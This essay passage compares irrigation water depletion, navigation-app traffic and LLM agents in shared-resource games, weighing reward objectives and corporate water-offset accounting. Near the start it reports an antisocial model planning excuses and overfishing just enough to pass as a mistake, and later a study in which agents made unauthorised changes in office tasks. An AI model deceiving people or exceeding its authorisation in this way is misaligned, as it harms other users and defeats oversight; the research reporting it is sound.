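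A single uncooperative agent can undo a group's restraint. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to four GPT-4o agents, average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6. The effect was larger in *Social Priors* (2026), which replaced one of five agents with a version trained to be antisocial. Groups of the original model lasted all 12 months, but groups with the replacement lasted 3.7 months on average, and none of the 15 lasted the full period. Conversation helps agents cooperate, but it also lets a cheating agent make excuses. The antisocial model sometimes planned one before it fished, choosing a catch just far enough over the 10-ton limit to pass as a mistake.

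Human groups often control cheats by punishing them, even when this leaves the punisher worse off, but that may not work for software. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested language models in a game where players choose how much to pay into a common fund. The option to punish others at one's own expense raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Sanctions that work among farmers therefore need to be tested on the software farmers use before anyone relies on them there.

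### Drivers who follow an app

Navigation apps, which already guide millions of drivers, are one example. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management Services* (2017) models a freeway and a set of parallel city streets. Without apps, most drivers stay on the slow freeway, even though the streets are quick. App users then move to the streets until both routes take equally long, which happens in the model when about 17% of drivers use an app. This is a Nash equilibrium, because no driver can save time by switching routes.

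Equal travel times are not necessarily the shortest overall. Suppose 100 drivers can take a freeway that always needs 30 minutes, or streets that need 10 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for every driver on them. (These figures are also invented.)

| Drivers on the streets | Minutes by street | Total saving (driver-minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 320 |
| 50 | 20 | 500 |
| 80 | 26 | 320 |
| 100 | 30 | 0 |

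An app that gives each driver the fastest route will keep sending cars to the streets until all 100 are there. When 80 drivers are on the streets, the next one to join them saves about 4 minutes but adds a combined 16 minutes or so to the others' journeys. The first users gain a lot, but once every driver uses the app, nobody arrives sooner than before it existed, and the people who live on those streets have 100 cars passing their homes.

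It is hard to establish how much traffic navigation apps have moved onto real local streets. Metz (2022), in *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, reports that traffic on Britain's minor roads grew by 26% between 2010 and 2019, compared with 12% on major roads. Metz considers navigation apps the most likely main cause, since vans account for only a small part of the growth and, before the apps, mainly drivers with local knowledge used such roads. But the figures do not show which drivers used an app, and most of the 26% comes from a statistical revision. The original sample of roads showed growth of 6%, and officials raised the estimate after a larger count in 2020. The revision conflicted with London's own traffic figures and led the government to review its method.

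Local reports are more dramatic but have the same weakness. The NZ Herald describes an increase of 45,000 cars a day on some residential streets in a Georgia suburb, where population growth had already overwhelmed the main junctions. WGBH's *The Road Less Traveled Not Since Waze Came to Los Angeles* (2016) reports that the city's transport department would not name any single reason for the extra traffic on side streets.

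A simulation can isolate the effect of navigation apps. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues applied real route recommendations from four companies, including Google and TomTom, to simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of drivers who followed the recommendations from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and ran the simulation ten times at each step.

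In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell in all three cities when a small share of drivers used navigation services, but the effect of wider adoption varied. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19% to 22% when every driver used them. In Rome, emissions were lowest at adoption rates between 20% and 70%, depending on the service, and four services led to higher emissions than no guidance once adoption passed certain thresholds. The increase ranged from 0.52% for TomTom's fastest routes to 9.10% for Bing Maps.

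These results do not support the complaint about local streets. As adoption rose, traffic moved towards highways and main roads, whose share of emissions in Florence grew from 18% to 36%. However, the simulation used recommendations based on typical traffic, not live conditions, so it left out sudden diversions around jams, which residents probably notice most. The simulated drivers without guidance also followed randomly altered routes, which may have put them on back streets more often than real drivers.

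One of the services, TomTom's eco-routing, takes fuel consumption into account, but emissions from the cars using it followed much the same pattern as with the other services. The published version of *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* attributes this to many drivers receiving similar advice. A test on an artificial street grid supports that explanation. Emissions kept falling as adoption rose when all cars made the same journey, but when two streams of traffic crossed, the fastest routes met in the middle and the improvement levelled off.

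The best evidence from real roads is a six-month Google experiment in ten large US cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). On alternate days, Google Maps added a penalty to about 100 congested stretches of road in each city, so that it favoured other routes that took about as long. This changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches and by 0.35% across all the roads affected, including those that received the diverted cars.

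The gain is small, but so was the change, and drivers without the app benefited too. The result shows that some of the congestion under the usual advice was avoidable. Because the comparison was between two kinds of guidance, it does not show that the city would be better off without apps. Speed and fuel use also do not measure the effects on residents of the roads that took the extra traffic.

*Measuring and Mitigating Traffic Externalities* (Kashner and Ross, 2024) does not study apps, but it uses house prices in the Boston area to estimate that missing cost. It estimates that the median household would pay about $3.50 to avoid one more car trip a month on its street. An extra car does the most damage where traffic is light. Moving a house from a fairly quiet street to a fairly busy one lowers its value by 20%, but adding the same number of cars to the busy street lowers values there by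 only 2.7%. An app that spreads traffic from main roads onto quiet ones could therefore save drivers time and still do more harm than good.

### Four points of comparison

| | Irrigation | Language-model experiments | Route guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | River or aquifer | Fish or stored energy | Road space |
| Omitted cost | Lost return flow and a falling water table | Less for every agent later | Delay to other drivers; noise and danger for residents |
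| Scale of adoption | One farm can harm a neighbour, and the effects add up | One bad agent in five can end the fishery | Benefits can fade or reverse as use spreads |
| Human response | Farmers grow thirstier crops or irrigate more land | None, because people only set the rules | Drivers may make more trips; residents and towns resist |

Only irrigation has return flow, the water that drains from a field back into the shared supply. A fish that one agent catches is lost to the others, so a record of catches measures depletion correctly. The same is true of water withdrawn by a farm that drains to the sea. The language-model experiments are therefore relevant to the aquifer game, in which users take too much, but they do not test the efficiency paradox, in which a user takes less water yet depletes the supply more.

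In all three cases, agents meet their own objectives while causing harm that those objectives leave out. In the energy experiment, the harm reached the same four agents within a few rounds, so a longer planning horizon would have been enough for them to account for it. However, a driver rarely suffers from the delay they cause to the traffic behind them, and a farmer may never learn that the water in a neighbour's well has dropped.

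The road results give a strong reason to test many copies of an agent together, because guidance that works well for the first tenth of drivers can fail when everyone uses it. In the simulation, giving each car an environmental objective was not enough because congestion depends on where everyone else is driving. Water that a crop turns into vapour is lost to the basin whatever the neighbours do, so an irrigation controller that fully accounted for depletion would not fail in the way eco-routing did. Irrigation still needs the test because farmers could use the saved water on other fields.

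Metz argues that when apps open up minor roads, they add capacity to the network and so encourage more driving, much as cheaper crop consumption encourages more irrigation. Some residents resist the extra traffic. In Los Angeles they filed false crash reports to divert drivers from their streets, as WGBH reported, and the Georgia suburb restricted turns at key junctions. Such defences may only move the problem. A researcher says in SNSF's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* that cars that leave one neighbourhood reappear in the next, just as a limit on one group of wells can leave more water for the neighbours to pump. One difference is that residents can see the cars, whereas nobody can see seepage stop.

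Coordination is also easier on the roads than in an irrigation basin. Google could change its routing for ten cities from one day to the next, whereas the controllers in a basin may come from many suppliers and be run by many farmers. Traffic also clears within hours, so Arora and Kreidieh could compare consecutive days on the same roads. Seepage can take years to reach a water table, so a basin manager who switched controllers on and off from day to day would learn almost nothing about the aquifer.

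## How could an objective take account of the basin?

Google eased congestion slightly by adding a penalty for certain roads to the scores its app uses to choose a route. A designer could similarly add the basin to an irrigation controller's objective. The controller could count depletion instead of withdrawal, face a charge for each unit depleted, work within a fixed limit, or share a reward with the other controllers in the basin. A brief search turned up no field controller trained with a basin-level term, so the case for each option rests on arithmetic and on experiments with other kinds of agent.

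### Counting depletion

The smallest change is to measure a different quantity. A controller that has to keep the crop watered would minimise:

- depletion = W[1 − r(1 − e)]

As before, W is withdrawal, e is irrigation efficiency and r is the share of unconsumed water that others can recover. The worked example starts with W = 100, e = 0.6 and r = 0.875, which gives a depletion of 65.

Changing what a controller minimises can reverse its decision. If crop consumption stays the same, a controller that minimises withdrawal would raise efficiency to 0.9. A controller that minimises depletion would stop only the 5 units of permanent loss, which would save the basin slightly more water than raising efficiency.

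Many controllers already estimate most of what they would need. *Mímir*, the language-model system tested on potato and maize fields, scores a season by a weighted sum of irrigation, crop stress, runoff and drainage. To count depletion instead, a designer could replace the three water terms with one:

- cost = w₁ × crop stress + w₂ × [evapotranspiration + (1 − r) × (runoff + drainage)]

Here each w is a fixed weight, and the bracket covers irrigation water, not rain. With r = 0.875, a millimetre that drains away is penalised an eighth as much as a millimetre that evaporates. The original formula penalises a drained millimetre most heavily, because it counts towards both the irrigation and drainage penalties. The farmer would still want separate terms for pumping costs and for nitrate, since drainage can pollute the aquifer it refills.

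The objective must still include the crop, because the surest way to minimise depletion is never to irrigate. *RLVP* (2026), a study of how to penalise AI agents for breaking rules, shows the same problem. Agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for the task, ended every training run with a success rate of zero.

### Charging for depletion

To weigh depletion against the crop, a designer can put a price on it. With a charge of q per unit:

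- reward = crop value − stress penalty − q × depletion

The choice of what to charge for changes the farmer's incentive to consume more after an upgrade. With a price on withdrawal, raising efficiency from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the cost of a unit of crop consumption by 33%. If the farm pays for depletion instead, that cost is the charge multiplied by the depletion that goes with each unit consumed:

- cost per unit consumed = q × [r + (1 − r)/e]

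At q = $1, the upgrade lowers it by only 6.4%, from $1.083 to $1.014. The farm gets a discount for stopping real losses, but not for keeping water that used to return to other users.

The effect on depletion follows from the same bracket. If demand has a constant price elasticity E, crop consumption is proportional to the unit cost raised to the power −E. Depletion is crop consumption multiplied by the bracket. So if the depletion charge is the farm's only water cost:

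- depletion is proportional to [r + (1 − r)/e]^(1 − E)

The upgrade reduces the bracketed term, so depletion falls whenever E is below 1. With a price on withdrawal, depletion falls only if E is below about 0.16.

| Elasticity (E) | Depletion after the upgrade, price on withdrawal | Depletion after the upgrade, charge on depletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 74.5 | 62.9 |
| 1 | 91.25 | 65 |
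| 1.2 | 99.0 | 65.9 |

The protection shown in the table depends heavily on the charge being the only water cost. Farms also pay to pump water, and an upgrade still cuts the pumping cost of each unit consumed by a third. If pumping made up half the farm's water cost before the upgrade, the total cost per unit consumed would fall by 20%, and depletion would rise at any elasticity above about 0.30. The charge would have to be large compared with the pumping bill to provide most of that protection.

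### Setting a limit

A limit removes the dependence on elasticity. The controller maximises the value of the crop minus its costs, subject to:

- W[1 − r(1 − e)] ≤ Dₘₐₓ, or equivalently W ≤ Dₘₐₓ / [1 − r(1 − e)]

With Dₘₐₓ = 65, the farm may withdraw 100 units at the old efficiency and 71.2 at the new one. Depletion can't exceed 65 on that field, however profitable more water would be. But nobody knows in advance what the limit will cost. In a severe drought, one more unit might save an orchard, and a farmer who faced a charge instead of a limit could pay for it.

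Xu and He's cotton program already has a kind of seasonal limit, but it caps the water applied and is based on how much the farm's comparison plot received rather than how much the basin can spare.

A seasonal limit also requires more planning than many controllers do. The program has to compare the value of using a unit of the allowance today with the value of using it in August, when the crop may need it more. A program that plans only a day ahead, as *Mímir* does, could use up the allowance by midsummer. A charge is easier for such a program to handle because it applies to each day's depletion separately.

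### What the designer has to know

All these formulas depend on r, and a wrong value can make a loss look like a saving. Suppose the farm raises its efficiency from 0.6 to 0.9 and cuts its withdrawal from 100 units to 80. The true r is 0.875, but the designer assumes 0.5.

| | Depletion with the assumed r (0.5) | Depletion with the true r (0.875) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 80 | 65 |
| After the upgrade | 76 | 73 |
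| Change | −4 | +8 |

The controller would record a saving of 4 units while other users lost 8. Any assumed value of r below 0.625 would make the loss appear as a saving here. The error would also weaken a depletion charge. With r set at 0.5, the upgrade cuts the cost of a unit consumed by 21% instead of 6.4%, and true depletion rises at any elasticity above about 0.28.

Even a correct annual r doesn't show when the water returns. In a dissertation modelling the Republican River basin in the central United States, Xiao Liu found that return flow from irrigation adds to groundwater recharge mostly between June and September, during the growing season. But under Sheridan 6, seepage may take years to reach the water table. A unit of water that returns this July is worth more to a neighbour who needs water now than one that returns in ten years.

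Where the water returns matters for the same reason. A more general charge would value water separately at its source and at its destination:

- charge = value at the source × withdrawal − value at the destination × recoverable return flow

Suppose the farm takes river water worth $1 a unit to other users, and its seepage feeds wells whose owners have no other supply and value it at $2 a unit. Before the upgrade, the farm costs other people $100 − $70 = $30. After the upgrade, with crop consumption unchanged, it costs them $66.70 − $11.70 = $55. Depletion falls from 65 units to 60.8, so a controller that counted only depletion would score the upgrade as an improvement, even though the cost to other people almost doubles.

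### Penalties for side effects

AI safety researchers have looked for objectives that don't require a designer to list every harm in advance and assign a penalty to each. Agents have improved, but they still need such objectives. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found that they made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs. They did so in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so checking only for success would have missed those cases.

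One general remedy is an impact penalty, which lowers the reward according to how far the agent's actions push the world away from some baseline:

- reward = task reward − β × distance from the baseline

The weight β sets how much the penalty matters. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) includes a small grid-world test in which a box blocks the agent's path to a goal. Pushing the box straight down traps it permanently in a corner. That route scores 45 on the visible reward but 35 once a hidden penalty for the trapped box is included. A short detour, which pushes the box sideways, scores 43 with or without the hidden penalty. To make the detour the better choice, an impact penalty would have to subtract just over 2 points for trapping the box.

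The baseline is harder to choose. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Using the starting state instead could penalise the agent for changes it did not cause, such as a water table that falls in a drought. Comparing with inaction also means that an agent that does nothing receives no penalty.

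For irrigation, these baselines give very different measures of impact. The upgraded farm that withdraws 80 units has an impact of 73 units compared with not irrigating at all, but only 8 compared with its old flood system. A farm that stopped irrigating would have no impact under the inaction baseline, even if a neighbour's well had depended on its seepage for decades. Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding whether the neighbour has a claim to that seepage, which is a question for water law.

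An older proposal, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), gave the agent extra reward for keeping itself able to do other tasks later. It also showed why a simple penalty for irreversible change fails when the task itself is irreversible, such as making an omelette. Growing a crop is also irreversible, because nobody can put the transpired water back. Rewarding a controller for its own future tasks might lead it to save water for next year's crop on the same farm, but it would give no weight to the neighbour's crop.

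### Rewards that count other people

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, addressed that gap by adding other agents' rewards to the agent's own:

- reward = own reward + α × other agents' reward

In one of their experiments, two agents each had to collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, build a box and leave. Each agent lost a point for every step. With α = 0, the learning agent left with the key and scored −24, while the other agent could not finish and scored −123. Once α exceeded about 0.011, the learning agent put the key back on its way out. This lowered its own score by one point and raised the other agent's by 90, so the total improved from −147 to −58. With α above 1, the learning agent let the other go first, which swapped their delays without improving the total.

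Such a small weight was enough because the favour required so little sacrifice. But in the ten-farm aquifer game, a farm that gives its neighbours' profits a weight of α would pump 94 − 54α units, so a weight of 0.011 would cut its pumping by only 0.6 units. At α = 0.5, each farm would pump 67 units and earn $43.55, instead of losing $65.80 at α = 0.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose a version that considers only whoever would be worst off. If an upgrade in a basin leaves 33.3 more units in the river and takes 29.2 from the wells, adding up the gains and losses could favour it, while a rule that protects the worst-off user could forbid it. An agent using either version needs to know what other people value, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how it would learn this or compare rewards measured on different scales.

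Later researchers have tried to avoid that problem by protecting people's options, whatever their goals. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use a measure called empowerment, which captures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. They trained assistants to help one simulated user on a small grid shared with a bystander. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of random layouts, depending on their objective and abilities.

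An assistant that inferred the user's goal harmed the bystander in 96% of layouts, the highest rate, and one that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27%, the lowest. Both had the same abilities, including the power to freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues then tried an objective that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only objective had harmed the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

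Empowerment would be a crude measure of harm to a well owner. A neighbour whose water table drops by five metres can still do everything they could before, at a higher cost, until the well fails. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a richer objective that combines people's long-term ability to pursue a wide range of goals and disfavours inequality between them. This objective relies on a model that predicts how actions affect everyone's power. A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), treats training that model as difficult and outside its scope. In a basin, the model would have to include both the people and the hydrology, which a designer needs for a depletion charge anyway.

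### A joint reward for a group

If every controller gives its neighbours' profits full weight, they all pursue one shared quantity:

- reward for each controller = total profit of all the farms

In the ten-farm game, each controller would then pump the joint optimum of 40 units. For the return-flow problem, the total would also have to include the harm depletion does to cities, rivers and well owners who do not farm.

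A shared total has a practical weakness, because each controller sees its reward change for reasons that have nothing to do with its own actions. Designers can instead give each agent the difference it makes:

- reward for controller i = total with controller i − total without it

This gives each controller the same incentive while filtering out much of what the others do. Splitting a joint penalty equally would fail. If a basin manager divided the cost of all pumping equally among ten farms, each would pay for only a tenth of the damage it caused, as already happens in the aquifer game.

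Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, tested a more selective way to split the penalty. In their example, each warehouse robot can safely carry a large shelf through a corridor, but several doing so at once block it. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty. It then estimates how much each robot could have reduced that penalty by acting differently on its own, and assigns more of the blame to robots that could have prevented more of the harm.

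In a test with two real robots, 40.3% of the states they encountered were harmful when they ignored side effects, compared with 10.3% under the blame-based method and 46.8% under a version of the considerate reward. Rustagi and Saisubramanian think this reward made each robot less cautious by reducing its penalty, although the increase from 40.3% is not much larger than the variation between runs. Rewarding a robot for considering others in general seems to help less than identifying which of its own actions to change.

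Their robots put the task first and reduce side effects only as far as a set tolerance allows. A controller built this way would reduce harm to the basin only when doing so hurt the crop little. The method also needs a monitor with a model of the side effects. For irrigation, the monitor would have to be a basin manager who could estimate how each farm's choices affect everyone else's water.

Existing water controllers contain parts of such a system. *A semi-centralized multi-agent RL framework for efficient irrigation scheduling* describes a coordinator that decides each day whether to irrigate and local agents that respond to conditions in their own zones, but all the zones lie within one field. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020), several learning agents share a simplified water system, and each is rewarded for supplying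 its own sector.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) presents the management of the Nile basin as a test with several conflicting objectives. Specialised water-management methods outperformed leading reinforcement-learning methods on this test. A basin authority that wanted to coordinate controllers might therefore do better to start with its existing planning tools.

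### What one controller cannot fix

A controller that accounts for its effects on neighbouring farms can lose its owner money. In the ten-farm game, a single farm that cuts back to 40 units loses another $145.80, while its nine neighbours gain $291.60 between them. The group is better off, but the owner has a strong financial reason to switch the controller off.

The neighbours in that game do not pump more when one farm pumps less, but real neighbours may. A neighbour with an unused water right could pump the water that a controller leaves for others. That water would still grow a crop, but the river and the aquifer might gain none of it.

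The owner can also undo the saving by irrigating a second field, as in the earlier example. Lankford and colleagues therefore include any added land when they total depletion, but a controller on the original field does not control whether the owner expands.

A simulator with a fixed area gives a controller no experience of expansion, so better training would not necessarily prepare it for decisions that involve expansion. The 2026 preprint *Behavioral feedbacks reshape blue–green water scarcity and sustainability trade-offs in irrigated agriculture* notes that most studies treat farmers' decisions as fixed and external to the water system. Its model of an irrigation district in China's Han River basin lets simulated farmers change their crops and irrigation as water conditions change. A similar simulator could test a basin-level objective more realistically if it also let farmers add land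 and replace their controllers.

### What belongs in the controller, and what in the rules

The charge in a controller's reward exists only in the controller's calculations. Unless someone actually bills the owner, the owner gives up profit by pumping less and gets nothing in return. A real charge would influence even a controller that maximised only its owner's profit. In the ten-farm game, each farm already bears $0.60 of the $6 damage from each unit it pumps. If a regulator charged the farm the other $5.40 per unit, such a controller would choose 40 units.

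If the regulator kept the $216 that each farm paid a year, each farm would lose $136, more than the $65.80 it lost when nobody restrained their pumping. If the regulator returned the $216 as a fixed sum, regardless of how much each farm pumped, each farm would keep its full $80 profit. Farmers could reasonably reject the first scheme and accept the second, even though both save the same amount of water.

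Rules that cover the whole farm and all its neighbours should therefore set the charge, the limit on depletion and the value of r, and decide who has a claim to return flow. These choices settle conflicts between people, and a supplier that made them privately would be allocating water without authority. A rule on the whole farm also covers the second field, and it still applies if the farmer changes controllers.

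The controller is better suited to decisions that depend on the day's soil and weather. It can divide a seasonal allowance between July and August, or avoid running sprinklers in hot, windy hours, when more water evaporates. It can also show the farmer how much water from a planned irrigation the crop would use, how much would evaporate and how much would drain below the roots. Where no rule exists, counting depletion is still useful if it helps the controller choose between equally profitable schedules. When reducing depletion also reduces the harvest, the owner will probably keep doing it only if they have to pay for depletion or stay within a limit.

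## Where should the boundary of an evaluation be drawn?

When an agency charges for depletion or subsidises efficient equipment, whether the policy appears to have worked can depend on what the agency measures and whose water it counts. The table compares two outcomes for the farm in the earlier example, which raises its efficiency from 0.6 to 0.9. In the first, its crops consume as much water as before. In the second, the farm cuts withdrawal by only a fifth and its crops consume more. The farm draws on a river that carries 100 units, and seepage from the farm feeds the neighbours' wells.

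| Measure | Before | After, same crop consumption | After, withdrawal cut by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation efficiency | 0.6 | 0.9 (better) | 0.9 (better) |
| Withdrawal | 100 | 66.7 (better) | 80 (better) |
| Depletion | 65 | 60.8 (better) | 73 (worse) |
| Water left in the river | 0 | 33.3 (better) | 20 (better) |
| Seepage to the wells | 35 | 5.8 (worse) | 7 (worse) |

Efficiency is the same in both outcomes, so it doesn't distinguish them. Ranking them by withdrawal gives the right order, but makes both look like savings. Depletion shows that the first outcome leaves 4.2 more units for other people and the second leaves 8 fewer. But depletion is a total, so it doesn't show how each outcome affects different people. Someone who cared only about the river would welcome either outcome, while a neighbour with a well would object to both.

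Crop consumption is not a safe substitute for depletion. Pérez-Blanco and colleagues give the example of a modernised centre pivot that needs about 20% less water because less evaporates from wet leaves or drifts away. If the farmer withdraws as much as before and uses it to irrigate more land, crop consumption rises, but other users lose nothing because the extra water the crops consume used to evaporate.

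### From one field to a district

Planners often forecast a programme's water savings by multiplying the saving per hectare in a field experiment by the number of hectares they will convert. According to Pérez-Blanco and colleagues, this shortcut is one reason people still believe that modern irrigation automatically saves water. The shortcut assumes that farmers will irrigate the same area, that they will grow the same crops, and that no one else could reuse the return flow. The third assumption is usually wrong, since others could reuse the return flow in 214 of the 230 cases that Pérez-Blanco and colleagues reviewed.

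Suppose a trial finds that an upgrade cuts withdrawal from 500 mm to 333 mm while crop consumption stays at 300 mm. A planner multiplies the 167 mm saving by 10,000 hectares and forecasts that the basin will gain 16.7 million cubic metres a year. The next table drops the three assumptions one at a time, with efficiency and r as in the worked example.

| Change in million cubic metres a year | Withdrawal | Depletion |
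|---|---|---|
| Same crops and area, but others reuse 87.5% of the unconsumed water | −16.7 | −2.1 |
| Crops also consume 10% more per hectare | −13.3 | +1.0 |
| Irrigated area also grows by 10% | −9.7 | +4.3 |

Even in the last row, pump meters across the district would record a 19% fall in withdrawals. A planner who compared the forecast with those readings would conclude that the programme had saved somewhat less water than expected, although it had left the basin worse off.

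In the first row a gain shrinks, and in the other two it becomes a loss. AI coding tools are an example of a gain that shrinks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Judging the tools by the amount of code written would greatly overstate the gain in finished software, though there was still a gain. Extra crop consumption can turn a gain into a loss because it takes water from other users, whereas unreleased code takes nothing from other programmers.

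A model can also have a narrow boundary built in. The maize model of Berbel and colleagues held the area of irrigated land fixed, and consumption barely changed after a switch to drip irrigation. They conclude that any rebound would come from factors other than efficiency, such as more irrigated land, different crops and market forces. That conclusion partly reflects the design, because a model with fixed land cannot show whether efficiency encourages farmers to expand. In the case of Portugal's Alqueva dam, the minister said that applying less water per hectare would allow the irrigated area to grow.

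### How a measure changed in a citation

The boundary can also shift when one author cites another. For example, the World Bank's 2017 report restated Ayars's finding about water applied as a claim about water consumed.

The Bank's corrected statement about yields was true, but Pérez-Blanco and colleagues point out that the Bank left out the qualification its readers most needed, that higher yields usually come with higher water consumption. They found the same mistake in a 2016 World Bank report, which also promised savings based on one study, although that study had explicitly noted that its savings were in water applied.

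Guidance that would prevent the mistake already exists. FutureWater (2020), a research company writing for the FAO, distinguishes apparent savings, which are cuts in withdrawal, from real savings, which are cuts in depletion (consumption plus return flow that nobody can recover). FutureWater (2025) describes a tool called REWAS that estimates both kinds of savings from field data, the irrigated area, and the recoverable share of the return flow.

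### Corporate credit for saved water

Companies now claim irrigation savings to offset their own water use. Amazon (2026) announced in February that it would work with the irrigation company Netafim to replace flood irrigation with drip on 120 hectares near Bengaluru and Hyderabad. Amazon expects this to save more than 325 million litres a year. The projects count towards its pledge to be "water positive" in India, which means returning more water to communities than its direct operations use.

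Amazon has since announced that it met the pledge early, by returning 120% of the water it used in 2025. The drip projects probably contributed nothing to that figure, since Amazon announced them only in 2026. They account for about 8% of the 4 billion litres a year that it expects from all its Indian projects.

The expected saving is 219 mm a year on the Bengaluru farms and 375 mm on the Hyderabad farms. With typical efficiencies of 0.5 for gravity irrigation and 0.9 for drip, a farm whose crops consume 422 mm a year would withdraw 375 mm less after switching to drip. The Hyderabad figure is therefore plausible as a reduction in withdrawal.

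The amount of water that becomes available to others depends on r, the share of unconsumed water that can be recovered. If the crops consume no more than before, the two projects would save their basins all 325 million litres at r = 0, but only about 41 million at r = 0.875. An 11% increase in crop consumption would cancel the saving at r = 0.875, and a 42% increase would cancel it at r = 0.5. Amazon's announcement gives no value for r and no limit on how much land the 110 farmers may irrigate.

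Amazon's *Water Positive Methodology* (2026) counts irrigation improvements as a way to replenish water, and follows *Volumetric Water Benefit Accounting (VWBA)* (Reig and Vionnet, 2021). That guide defines replenishment as returning water to the local catchment with a "measurable and positive impact" on its supply, quality and accessibility. But for catchments that are short of water, it lists both reduced withdrawal and reduced consumption as suitable indicators.

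Stewart, Radtke and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Volumetric Water Benefit Accounting (VWBA) Withdrawal Method*, explain how to apply the first of these to farms. The basic formula is:

- water benefit = withdrawal without the project − withdrawal with the project

They draw the boundary around the irrigated plots where the improvements take place. In the second outcome for the example farm, a company would earn a credit of 20 units, although depletion rose by 8. VWBA also has a method that compares consumption, which would show an increase for the same farm. Stewart and colleagues want each project to demonstrate a cut in withdrawal because "it indicates a net benefit". That is true for the farm's pumping but not necessarily for the catchment.

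Amazon prefers projects in the same small river basin as the facilities whose water use they offset, and it has outside experts estimate the benefits. But if those experts use the withdrawal method, they measure the benefits at the fields rather than across the basin. An auditor could then confirm every figure without learning whether anyone downstream had more water.

Offsetting water withdrawals with reductions in withdrawals elsewhere is fairer in some cases than others. Amazon's water use in India is mostly for toilets, kitchens and drinking, and much of that water leaves as sewage that a city can treat and reuse. Withdrawal figures then overstate depletion on both sides of the account. A data centre that cools its servers by evaporation, however, loses much of its water as vapour. If it offset this with drip projects that mainly reduced return flow, the account could balance while the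 basin lost water.

### The correction for rain

Farmers irrigate less in wet years, so a company could claim credit for the weather. Stewart and colleagues try to prevent this by adding a correction to the formula. They take average rainfall over the 5 to 10 years before the project, recalculate the average with the project year included, and add the difference between the old average and the new one. With N earlier years, this simplifies to:

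- correction = (earlier average − project year's rain) ÷ (N + 1)

The correction is much too small to remove the effect of one year's weather. Suppose the project year brings 110 mm more usable rain than the average of the previous ten years, and farmers irrigate 110 mm less as a result. The formula subtracts 10 mm, and the project gets credit for the other 100 mm even if the equipment saved no water.

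A dry year would produce the opposite error, so the errors should roughly cancel over a long period. But Stewart and colleagues also recommend making no claim when the calculated benefit is negative, which removes some dry years from the total. They recommend the same when floods made irrigation unnecessary, which removes some of the largest false credits. Comparing converted farms with similar unconverted ones in the same year would avoid most of the problem.

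### Credit for software

Companies also claim credit for software. Amazon's *Water Replenishment Project Portfolio* (2025) credits 200 million litres a year to a project near Zaragoza in Spain, where a company called Agrow uses AI to advise farmers when to irrigate. The farmers still decide, so this is not automatic control, but it has the same aim. If the advice mainly stops overwatering, crops will consume about as much water as before. Farmers will take less water from the Ebro, and less will drain back into it, carrying less fertiliser. That could be well worth paying for without adding anywhere near 200 million litres a year to the basin's supply.

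A pipeline project on the same river is similarly ambiguous. It pipes nutrient-rich runoff from fields to a poplar grove, which keeps the nutrients out of the Ebro and reduces the need to irrigate the grove from the river. If each litre of runoff replaces a litre from the river, the project makes the Ebro cleaner without increasing its flow. Amazon credits the project with 169.8 million litres a year and classes it under water supply reliability.

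A second edition of the guide, VWBA 2.0, came out in 2025. Weintraub, Moskus and Selvendiran (2025), in *VWBA 2.0 versus VWBA 1.0*, write that most calculation methods are unchanged. They advise a company to stop claiming a benefit if it is no longer involved in the project, if the project no longer works as designed, or if nobody can confirm its performance. A farm that used its saved water on a second field could pass all three tests.

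Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Coca-Cola were among the companies that paid for WRI's *Volumetric Water Benefit Accounting 2.0*. That is a reason for outside checks on where its methods draw the boundary, though it doesn't make the methods wrong. The guidance is voluntary, and it recommends conservative assumptions and tells companies to avoid double counting, so a company that wanted a stricter test could choose the consumption method now.

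The conservation group WWF makes the broader argument that nobody has convincingly shown the "water positive" concept works, and that the concept may encourage companies to focus on volumes of water instead of lasting change in a basin. It also considers replenishment poorly suited to farming, which uses several times as much water as companies' own facilities.

### European subsidies

The European Union's rule that at least half of the "water saved" must go to environmental goals has the same weakness. If officials measure the saving at the pump, the example farm can meet the rule while its depletion rises. The potential saving in depletion is 4.2 units. If half of that goes to the environment, depletion must fall to 62.9, and the farm can withdraw only about 69.

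Officials have often failed to apply even the simpler test. Irrigazette's *From Infrastructure to Plot* summarises a 2021 report by the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending. The auditors examined 11 member states. For one of the funds that pay for irrigation equipment, they mostly found no evidence that authorities checked whether recipients met the environmental conditions. Eight of the 11 states used EU money to support water-intensive crops in areas under high water stress. The article adds that many farms lack working meters where the law requires them.

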